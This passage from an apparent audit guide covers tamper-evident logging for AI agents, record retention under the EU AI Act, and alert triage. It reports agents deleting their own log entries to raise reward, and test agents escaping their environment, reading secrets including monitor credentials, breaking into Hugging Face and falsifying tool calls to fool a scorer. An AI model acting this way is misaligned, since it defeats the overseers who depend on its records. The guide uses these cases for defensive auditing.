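None of these mechanisms helps if the harness never wrote the record. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two versions of the same month. In one, an agent sent two emails, both approved. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The two logs are identical, as are their hashes, signatures and outside copies, so no test that uses only the log can show which month took place.

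Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm hands over a signed and chained log of an agent's actions. The log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The auditor can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account, but does know that the discrepancy needs explaining. Zhao recommends that every deployment name a second source of records, such as a gateway, for each kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

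The second writer is just as important for judging whether entries are true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a coding agent's harness so that it kept a false record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The harness's own hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because it protected the false version.

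An unmodified harness can also omit events from its records. SWE-agent, a harness that many researchers use, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model requested several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 runs with one model produced records that looked orderly but were incomplete.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the harness, where it calls the model and where it acts on other systems, two points it can't bypass. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In those runs, the model provider's stored copy of each call also matched the outside record exactly. An auditor should ask whether the provider keeps such copies and will release them, since neither the company nor the harness vendor can edit them.

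Few companies will find this protection built into their agent framework. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The best three had an append-only log written by the framework itself.

Numbering the records reveals some omissions. If the log skips from call 8,411 to call 8,413, the record of call 8,412 is missing. But a call that never received a number leaves no gap. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated both cases. When logs lost individual records at random, a range calculated from the gaps contained the true number of actions 94% of the time. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers, the range contained the true number only 0.2% of the time.

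Theodoro also estimates how many actions were missing from every log, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the harness recorded 900 calls, the gateway recorded 800, and 720 appear in both logs. The gateway therefore recorded 80% of the harness's calls. If it also recorded 80% of all calls, there were 1,000 in total. The two logs together contain 980 different calls, so about 20 are missing from both.

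In a live test with real losses, a version of this method gave a range that contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. One of its sources was the final state of the systems the agents had changed, and without it the range was right in only 10 runs. The estimate can be badly wrong with no visible sign, for example when the logs lose some kinds of action more often than others. An auditor could use it to decide whether to look harder for missing records, but shouldn't use it as evidence that a log is complete.

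### Keeping the agent and its administrators away from the log

Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes on request and sometimes unprompted because it raised their reward. The Five Eyes agencies' advice to give agents no write access to logs seems to conflict with having the agent's harness send the records. There is no conflict if the SOC separates sending a record from editing one:

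1. The model requests a tool call. None of its tools can reach the log store.
2. The harness writes the action record from its own data and sends it to a collector, a program on another machine. The harness's credential for the collector allows it to add records and do nothing else.
3. The collector adds its own sequence number and time of arrival, links the record into the chain, saves it and confirms.
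4. The harness runs the tool call under a different account from its own, so that nothing the agent runs can read the logging credential or edit records waiting to be sent.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. If an agent can run commands on the harness's server under the harness's account, a prompt injection could make the agent edit the waiting records or use the credential. *aiAuthZ* goes further and keeps all keys and rules off the agent's machine. A separate machine decides whether to allow each call and writes the record.

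Someone who steals the logging credential could add false records but couldn't remove true ones. The collector's arrival timestamps would also expose backdated records. An auditor can test whether records are protected by trying to edit and delete a test record with the harness's credential. The collector should reject both attempts.

An engineer who runs both the triage agent and the log store can change the agent's instructions, let it open the firewall, and then delete the evidence. The SOC should therefore give the log store to a team that can't change the agent, and prevent the agent's administrators from changing the log store. Requests to delete records or shorten their storage period should need approval from someone outside both teams.

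The auditor should list every account with administrator rights on each system and look for people who appear on both lists, because an organisation chart won't show whether the roles are separate in practice. Both lists should include identity administrators, who can often give themselves any role. If a small company has too few people to separate the roles, a copy of the records held outside the company matters more.

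The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. In the SOC, a second system could raise an alert if the triage agent is working but no new records arrive for five minutes. At the agent's usual rate, about 83 records would be missing by then.

### What Agent Flight Recorder adds and what it costs

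Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder combines several of these mechanisms in one prototype. It records each action, from the model's request to the effect, and links the records in a hash chain. Every 100 records, it builds a hash tree and combines the tree's root with the previously published value. It publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers and controlled by no single organisation. If someone deleted a whole batch of records, the next published value would no longer match.

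The company encrypts the contents of each record with a separate key and stores them off the blockchain. It can then give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Because the chain includes only hashes of the contents, the company can later destroy the contents, for example to comply with a privacy law, without breaking the chain.

The researchers measured what each layer adds, mostly with synthetic actions on one computer. They then altered the log at ten positions and noted which changes each version detected:

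| Version | Median time per record | Size per record | Edits and deletions detected | False second histories detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 20 µs | 272 bytes | None | None |
| With structured records and a hash chain | 48 µs | 477 bytes | 9 of 10 | None |
| With hash trees | 49 µs | 512 bytes | 10 of 10 | None |
| With blockchain anchoring | 48 µs | 512 bytes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

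The hash chain did not detect changes to the last record because no later record existed to reveal them. The tree detected those changes because it had stored the record's original hash. An intruder who controlled the machine could also rewrite the tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that detecting deletions from the end of the log after a takeover requires copies stored elsewhere.

The last column covers the case where someone keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people. Each version is consistent on its own, so no one can detect the fraud without comparing the versions with the published values.

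For the triage agent, the recorder would use about 8 seconds of computing time a day and about 12 MB of storage. Most of that time is for building and signing the batches, which takes about 30 milliseconds at every hundredth record and would hardly delay an investigation.

The cost of publishing depends almost entirely on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that publishing 100,000 records in 1,000 batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At those prices, publishing a batch every 10 minutes, or 52,560 times a year, would cost the SOC about $121 a year on the first network or $362,000 on Ethereum. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the fees, which change a lot.

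The design explicitly does not aim to ensure that the log is complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses a record before it enters a batch, the published values will still match. If the company loses the log's contents, the blockchain proves only that a log existed.

### Registering records with an outside service

A company can also hand its signed records to an independent organisation. Emirdag (2026) proposes rules for this in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in a log that others can check.

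Under the proposal, the company that runs the agent creates and signs a record of each important action. It sends the record to an evidence custodian, an independent party with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The custodian rejects a record if its format, signature, sequence number or link to the previous record is wrong, or if it arrives more than 300 seconds after the harness captured it. Otherwise, the custodian adds the record to write-once storage and returns a signed receipt.

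An auditor can check a record months later without the company's help. The auditor hashes the contents, recomputes the link to the previous record, checks the company's signature, and confirms that the sequence number is one higher than the previous record's. The company has to keep its signing key in a hardware security module or something equally secure, and replace the key at least once a year. The custodian keeps the old public keys so that auditors can still check old records.

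Emirdag says the guarantees are void if the company and the custodian are the same organisation, and that they fail if the two collude. An auditor should therefore check who owns the custodian and who pays it. A custodian that gets most of its income from one customer has an interest in keeping that customer happy, even if it meets the formal requirements.

The proposal is less convincing on missing records. Emirdag treats a gap in the numbering as evidence that someone suppressed a record, even if an attacker has compromised the system that captures the records. But an attacker who suppresses a record before it gets a number leaves no gap. The proposal also covers only "material" actions, such as opening regulated data or changing a configuration, including a firewall's. Closing an alert might not count, even though a poisoned note causes harm by getting alerts wrongly closed. The SOC would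 have to add alert closures to its own list of material actions.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) makes narrower claims for a similar design. A receipt proves that the holder of a certain key issued a record and that no one has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the record was true, that a named person approved the action beforehand, or that the action had any effect. Toraman also warns that registration alone doesn't stop the service from showing different people different logs, so someone has to monitor the log and check consistency proofs.

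Neither proposal is a standard. The IETF published the SCITT architecture in June 2026, but the interface for submitting records is still being edited, according to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page. Emirdag's draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026, and Toraman's runs until February 2027. The reference entry for Emirdag's draft lists the author's employer as VERIDIC, the company behind the evidence format that the draft uses, so Emirdag has a commercial interest in its adoption. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a session on auditing agents, set aside 45 minutes to discuss a charter, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

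### Choosing between a public ledger and a simpler copy

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to put the latest hash. They didn't test the alternatives to a blockchain, so the comparison rests on argument:

| Where the hash goes | Whom the checker has to trust | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| A signed summary sent to the other party | The holder of the signing key | Two companies that deal with each other directly |
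| A timestamping authority | The authority | Parties that accept the same authority |
| A transparency log | The log's operator, unless others monitor it | Parties that already use the same log |
| A public blockchain | That the network keeps running and its entries stay final | Parties with no intermediary they all trust |

A blockchain is most justified when the organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. Suppose one company's agent asks another company's agent to act, and someone who is a customer of neither company suffers a loss. That person may have no reason to trust either company's log, or an auditor chosen by one of them. A hash published on a blockchain lets them check whether the record has changed since the hash was published, without relying on the companies or the auditor.

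This advantage is limited because the customer still has to know which blockchain account belonged to the company's recorder. If the company never announced this, it could keep two logs under two accounts and later present the one it preferred. The customer also needs the record itself, which the company may refuse to hand over. In a SOC, publishing after every 100 records also reveals how busy the agent is. An attacker who saw the rate jump might conclude that the company had noticed the break-in. Publishing at fixed times avoids this.

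Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. That seems right if the auditor trusts whoever controls the storage. If top management could be suspects, the SOC should also send the latest hash to its outside auditor every 10 minutes, which costs almost nothing. It could send the same hash to the harness's vendor in case the two companies have a dispute. Neither company could then change the shared records without contradicting the other's copy of the hash.

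A stronger option for actions on outside systems is to have the receiving system sign the record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a protocol in which each service that an agent calls signs a receipt and publishes it, encrypted, in a log that other parties also sign. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it can forge the receipt, even with full control of the harness. But every service has to support the protocol, so the SOC can't adopt it alone. It also adds less protection for records from the SOC's own firewall, because the company controls the firewall's key.

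### Who could still falsify the record

Each row of the table includes the protections of the rows above it. "New records only" means that someone could make the harness omit a record or write a false one, but couldn't change records already saved. The administrator is one person acting alone.

| Arrangement | The agent | An administrator | The harness's vendor | The organisation itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
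| Ordinary log on the harness's server | Yes, if its tools can reach the file | Yes | Yes, through an update to the harness | Yes |
| Hash chain in the same place | Yes, by rebuilding the chain | Yes, by rebuilding the chain | Yes, through an update | Yes |
| Separate log store that the harness can only add to, with separate administrators | No | Log administrator: stored records. Agent administrator: new records only | New records only | Yes |
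| Write-once storage | No | New records only, unless the administrator can lift the lock | New records only | New records, and old ones if it can lift the lock or close the account |
| Latest hash sent outside every 10 minutes | No | As above, but changes to records older than the last copy would show | New records only | As above, but changes to records older than the last copy would show |
| Regular comparison with receipts that outside services sign | No | Only for actions that those services don't see | Only for actions that those services don't see | Only for actions that those services don't see, or with a service's help |

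## Which rules require records and how long to keep them

Even a record that no one can falsify is useless if the company deletes it before an investigator needs it. Laws and contracts set some minimum retention periods, and data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data. Guidance such as the Five Eyes agencies' paper or Sharif's draft format is not binding unless a regulator adopts it or a contract includes it.

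### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, deal with logs, and all three apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

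Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that for other systems, the contents depend on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. A high-risk agent's log would therefore have to include the notes it retrieved only if someone had identified memory poisoning as a risk.

Articles 19 and 26 set the retention period. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, covers providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the matching duty for deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be longer than six months but can't be shorter unless other law provides otherwise.

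Each party has to keep only the logs it controls. If the ticket assistant were high-risk, its vendor would have to keep the logs stored on the vendor's servers, and the company might have no duty to keep copies. The company's contract with the vendor should therefore guarantee access to those logs.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing an agent's model might count as a significant change, so the company should keep a dated version history.

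Some documents still give the old date of August 2026. One is the March version of Sharif's format, which also wrongly places the six-month minimum in Article 12.

Vendors also have no official EU standard to follow for logs. Systems that meet a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. By late October 2026 only one such standard existed for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff have since updated.

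### When a security agent counts as high-risk

Most SOC agents fall outside these duties. The Act classes a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Cybersecurity isn't among the eight areas in Annex III.

The nearest area is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in road traffic, the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and critical digital infrastructure. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A recital is an explanatory paragraph that guides how courts read the law. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks. The Commission considers this system out of scope, noting that it alerts security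 staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

An agent that can isolate the computers controlling a grid doesn't fit that description. Under the Act's amended definition, a component can also qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that this can include systems that seem unrelated to safety. A power company could argue from the recital that its agent serves only cybersecurity, but a regulator could reply that isolating the wrong computer might cut power to a hospital. The safest course is to deny the agent access to those computers.

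An ordinary company is more likely to enter the employment area by accident. This area includes tools that monitor workers' behaviour or affect dismissals, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The triage agent investigates machines and accounts, so it probably falls outside this area. If the company started using it to score employees as possible insider threats, the agent would probably become high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile people, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI implications for the workplace*. The company would also have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the agent this way.

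Security software built into a regulated product is a separate case. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance treats cybersecurity AI in such products as potentially in scope. The 2026 amendment excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety. This case would rarely matter for an agent that a SOC runs on its own servers.

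These readings could change because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The auditor should record the agent's intended use in the scope statement and check the classification again whenever that use changes.

### What older rules already require

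Rules written for ordinary computer systems also apply to an agent's logs. NIST's SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must follow and others may adopt, requires each audit record to show what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it ended, and who or what was involved. The organisation sets the retention period, but it must be long enough to support investigations after the event.

Businesses that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) under their contracts with banks and card companies. It requires them to keep audit logs for 12 months, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis. The standard also covers systems that can affect the security of card data, even if they don't store any. If the triage agent can edit the firewall rules that protect payment servers, the standard probably covers its records.

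A company that runs a SOC for other businesses in the EU may also fall under Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. It requires managed security service providers, among others, to keep and back up logs for a period they set in advance and to protect the logs from unauthorised changes.

Only one of these texts explicitly requires cryptographic protection of logs:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Minimum retention | Protection against changes |
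|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Six months | None specified |
| SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | The organisation decides | Cryptographic protection for high-impact systems |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle card payments | 12 months | Software that raises an alert if someone changes existing log data |
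| Regulation 2024/2690 | Managed security providers and some other digital services in the EU | The organisation decides | Protection from unauthorised changes, by any suitable method |

A vendor that says Article 12 requires hash chains is therefore wrong, although hash chains may still be worth having. Sharif's draft also maps its features to PCI DSS 4.0.1, but the March version uses requirement numbers from an older edition. For example, it lists log integrity under 10.5, which now covers retention. An auditor should check such mappings against the standard.

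### Personal data and secrets in the log

The triage agent's full records contain colleagues' emails, login histories and sometimes passwords. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data, and people can ask the company to erase data about them. These rules still apply under the AI Act, whose six-month minimum retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

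The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data that a law requires the company to keep. The deployer of a high-risk agent could probably rely on that exception for the logs it must keep under Article 26. The Act imposes no such duty for the triage agent, so the SOC needs another reason to keep its logs, such as network security. It should write down why it needs each kind of record for the chosen period.

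Write-once storage makes the conflict worse, because a lock that stops an administrator from destroying evidence also stops the company from erasing an email it no longer has grounds to keep. There are three main ways around this:

| Method | What remains after erasure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the hash in the protected record and the text in a separate store | The action record and the hash | The text has less protection, so someone could delete it to hide something |
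| Encrypt the text and destroy the key later | The action record and unreadable text | Anyone who can destroy the key can destroy the evidence |
| Keep the text for less time than the action record | The action record | No one can replay a session if the incident comes to light late |

Someone can guess a short value from its hash, so the harness should add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and delete that number when it deletes the text. Sharif requires companies to treat hashes of personal data as data they may also have to erase.

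When a protected record contains personal data, Sharif's format replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the old record's ID, time and hash and gives the reason for deletion. The next record still matches the old hash, so the chain can pass its check. But nothing in the chain confirms the reason, so an administrator could erase the record of a firewall change and label the deletion a privacy request. The SOC should add a new record to the chain for each deletion, showing who requested it and who outside the team approved it.

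Destroyable keys suit write-once storage better. The harness encrypts each email or tool result with its own key, stores the encrypted text under the lock, and keeps the key elsewhere. Destroying the key makes every copy of the text unreadable, including backups, without changing the stored file. The chain still passes its check if it covers the encrypted text. One key for each of the 24,000 daily calls would mean about 8.8 million keys a year, or 280 MB at 32 bytes each. A single key for all the agent's records would be simpler, but the company couldn't erase one email without making all the records unreadable.

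The key store needs as much protection as the log. Destroying a key should require the same approvals as deleting a record, and the company must also remove the destroyed key from the key store's backups. An auditor can test this by encrypting a harmless test email, having the company destroy the email's key, and trying to recover the text from a backup.

The harness should replace passwords and access keys with a label before it stores the text, because an intruder could use one long before the retention period ends. The label can identify the account, so an investigator can still tell which password the agent saw. Filters miss some secrets, so the auditor can put a fake password in a test email and search every store for it. If a real password turns up, the company should change it before cleaning the log.

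### A retention schedule for the triage agent

The best choice for the SOC is probably a combination of the three methods. It can keep short action records for a long time and encrypt the full text with keys that it destroys much sooner:

| What the SOC keeps | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Action records, including approvals, refusals and note retrievals | 24 months, the latest 12 immediately searchable | Exceeds the PCI DSS minimum and helps with intrusions found late |
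| Full prompts, tool results and the model's reasoning | 6 months | Allows replays, but holds the most personal data |
| Text the agent read before an isolation or firewall change | 12 months | Explains the actions with the most serious effects |
| Source text of each memory note | As long as the note exists, plus 12 months | The note can affect sessions long after the agent read the source |
| Versions of instructions, rules and settings | The agent's lifetime, plus 24 months | Investigators need them to interpret old records |
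| Hashes and receipts | As long as the records they protect | Without them, no one can check those records |

These retention periods are judgements, so a data protection specialist should review them for the company. Action records also contain personal data, such as which laptop an employee used. The SOC can limit exposure of this data by identifying staff by number ("analyst 14") and restricting access to the list matching numbers to names.

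A retention period also has to outlast the audit. If the SOC kept full text for only 90 days, it would delete the 1 September records on 30 November, the day after the audit period ended. Keeping the text for six months gives the auditor until the end of February to examine the first day's sessions.

Six months is still short for an intrusion that no one notices. If the SOC had kept everything for six months and discovered the false scanner note on 1 June 2027, it would already have deleted all records from before 1 December 2026, including the 58 sessions that the auditor traced. Under the schedule above, the SOC would still have the email behind the note and the action records, which identify those sessions and the 40 alerts that the agent closed. It would no longer have the full text of the sessions, so analysts would have to reinvestigate the alerts using the company's network and login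 logs. The SOC should therefore keep those logs for at least 12 months.

Some intrusions have lasted longer than six months. Customers of the software company SolarWinds began receiving updates with a hidden backdoor in March 2020, and the campaign became public that December. A customer who kept logs for six months would have lost the records of roughly the first three months. Attackers entered the systems of the hotel group Starwood in 2014, and its later owner, Marriott, discovered them in 2018. Even the 24-month schedule would have covered only about half of that intrusion.

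Keeping the full text for 24 months would help in such cases, and at 526 GB a year the storage would be affordable. But the company would hold two years of colleagues' emails in a log that is a target for attackers. A company that handles card payments, or has discovered intrusions late before, would have a stronger case for keeping the full text for 12 months.

The SOC needs a way to suspend scheduled deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. The suspension must cover encryption keys as well as files, because the preserved files would be unreadable if an automatic job destroyed their keys. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office can also order companies it supervises to retain the data it needs to assess compliance. The Office mainly supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, so such an order is more likely to reach a vendor than the SOC.

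A written schedule doesn't prove that the company follows it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that the policies cover their AI systems. The auditor can choose a session near the end of each retention period and ask the SOC to retrieve it and decrypt any text in it. The auditor should then try to retrieve text past its deletion date, and the attempt should fail.

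## How to review the records and reconstruct an incident

A SOC can keep all its records for the right period and still miss an incident because no one looks at them. The triage agent makes 24,000 calls a day, far more than anyone can read, so software has to check every call against simple rules while people read a much smaller selection.

### What programs check and what people read

A program can run these checks at least once a day:

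| Automatic check | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|
| A named person approved each isolation and firewall change before it happened | The agent got around the approval step, or the harness lost the approval |
| Each request has a result | The harness crashed, or the tool never answered |
| The versions of the model, harness and instructions match the scope statement | A vendor or an insider changed the agent |
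| The daily scripted test actions appear in the log | Logging has stopped for some type of action |
| The harness's log agrees with the tools' own logs | A record is missing or false, or someone used the agent's credentials elsewhere |

In the last check, a change that appears only in the firewall's log points to a stolen credential or a lost record. If the change appears only in the harness's log, it may have failed, or the harness's record may be false. If the two logs disagree about the target, the tool may have done something other than what the model requested. Records don't all arrive at once, so the program should wait a few minutes before reporting a mismatch. A person should investigate every mismatch among the 40 daily isolations and firewall changes. For the thousands of log searches, the SOC can start by comparing hourly totals.

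Each morning, an analyst who doesn't run the agent could reinvestigate ten closed alerts and read two sessions from start to finish. Reading a whole session can reveal harm that no single call shows, such as data theft that combines a log search with a web lookup.

A random sample will probably miss a rare harmful call, just as it will probably miss a single planted note. If 3 of the 24,000 calls are harmful, a sample of 200 has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of them. To find all three, the SOC needs a detector that examines every call.

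### Why most alerts about the agent are false

Suppose the detector flags 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. With 3 harmful calls and 23,997 harmless ones a day, it raises an average of 2.7 true alerts and about 120 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

2.7 / (2.7 + 120) ≈ 2.2%

At five minutes per alert, an analyst would spend about ten hours a day to find fewer than three harmful calls. Even a detector that caught all three would barely help, because only 2.4% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would help much more, raising the share of real alerts to about 18%.

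The SOC can also rank alerts by how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could undo it. This table assumes that the agent closes 1,800 alerts and makes 2,000 web lookups a day:

| Type of call | Calls a day | False alerts a day | Can the SOC undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolations and firewall changes | 40 | 0.2 | It can reverse the change, but not the outage or the traffic already let through |
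| Web lookups | 2,000 | 10 | No, if company data has left |
| Alert closures | 1,800 | 9 | It can reopen the alert, but the attacker has gained time |
| Everything else, mostly searches and reading | 20,160 | 101 | There is usually nothing to undo |

Ranking changes which alerts people see first, but it doesn't remove any false ones. If all three harmful calls fall in the first three rows, the analyst reads about 22 alerts in under two hours, and about 12% of them are real. But a harmful log search, such as one that exposes a colleague's private data, would go unread that day, along with about 100 false alerts. The first row has only 40 calls, so a second person can check them all, including those the detector didn't flag.

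Combining signals can help even more. If two independent detectors had these error rates and the SOC looked only at calls that both flagged, it would get about 0.6 false alerts and 2.4 true ones a day. Real detectors are rarely independent, since the same odd but harmless session may set off both. Still, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a similar method with finding the July intrusion. A language model sorted the company's security data, and the correlation between several signals revealed the attack.

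A detector can also stop working without anyone noticing. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes how security teams can insert synthetic events to catch this. The SOC could plant a few harmless events each week that the detector should flag, and count how many reach an analyst.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their intended environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff and tools had noticed signs of trouble for weeks:

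| Date | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
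| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the known weakness, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal identities | Responders began stopping the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes later |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

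OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so a real alarm looks like part of the test. A SOC has a similar problem, because its triage agent handles malicious addresses and emails all day.

The warnings also reached different people. The responders in June knew about the message board, but the leaders in July did not understand its importance. A SOC could keep one case file for each agent that lists every alert about it, including those closed as harmless. Whoever handles the third alert can then read it alongside the first two.

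On 19 July, in the hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the evaluation, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Some of that time was spent working out what the alert meant, so a SOC needs to decide in advance when it will stop an agent without yet knowing the cause.

### How the two companies connected their investigations

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

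On 20 July, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. When it asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two because the intruder had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as when OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own evidence. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

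The companies made the connection through credentials, a server name and an account, without needing to understand the agents' behaviour. A SOC should therefore be able to search its agent's records quickly for any identifier that an outsider sends. It can compare hashes of credentials so that neither side has to reveal a working password.

Other victims have waited much longer to learn of an incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September, according to *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026).

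### What OpenAI changed in monitoring and escalation

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It now requires them whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. By November, OpenAI said it monitored most uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

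OpenAI now also pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if no one responds, and is writing rules on when to escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop or restart a run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as one of models pursuing their tasks in unacceptable ways.

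In June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new 30-minute rule, a serious alert stops the work unless someone can show that the alert is false.

A SOC can adopt this rule only where false alerts are rare. If each of the 120 daily false alerts could pause the triage agent, the agent would hardly ever run. But isolations and firewall changes produce only 0.2 false alerts a day, so the rule would cause a needless pause at most about once every five days.

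OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this one. Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning can also be misled when the model misunderstands its situation, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

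### How Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical timeline of the incident. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, over four and a half days from 9 to 13 July. The investigators recovered the actions from the agent's own logs, which they found on an outside machine it had used as a base. They then matched the actions with Hugging Face's platform records. They retrieved only some of the agent's logs, so the true number of actions may be higher.

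noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day. Saturday 11 July had 7,677 and Sunday had 3,892, so about two thirds of the recovered actions fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did a second reconstruction, starting from OpenAI's side. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

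The two reconstructions differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. METR concluded they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. An investigator can therefore get the actions largely right and still be wrong about why the agents took them.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified tool calls, where the record showed one command but a different one had run. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested they wanted to fool the scorer, not human investigators. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. This is a strong reason for auditors to compare an agent's transcript with logs from the systems it acted on.

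The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them and check its method against exact times for 20 calls. Resets of the agents' machines had also removed small parts of many transcripts. If the triage agent's harness timestamps each record and immediately sends it to another machine, investigators won't face either problem.

### Preparing the analysis tools in advance

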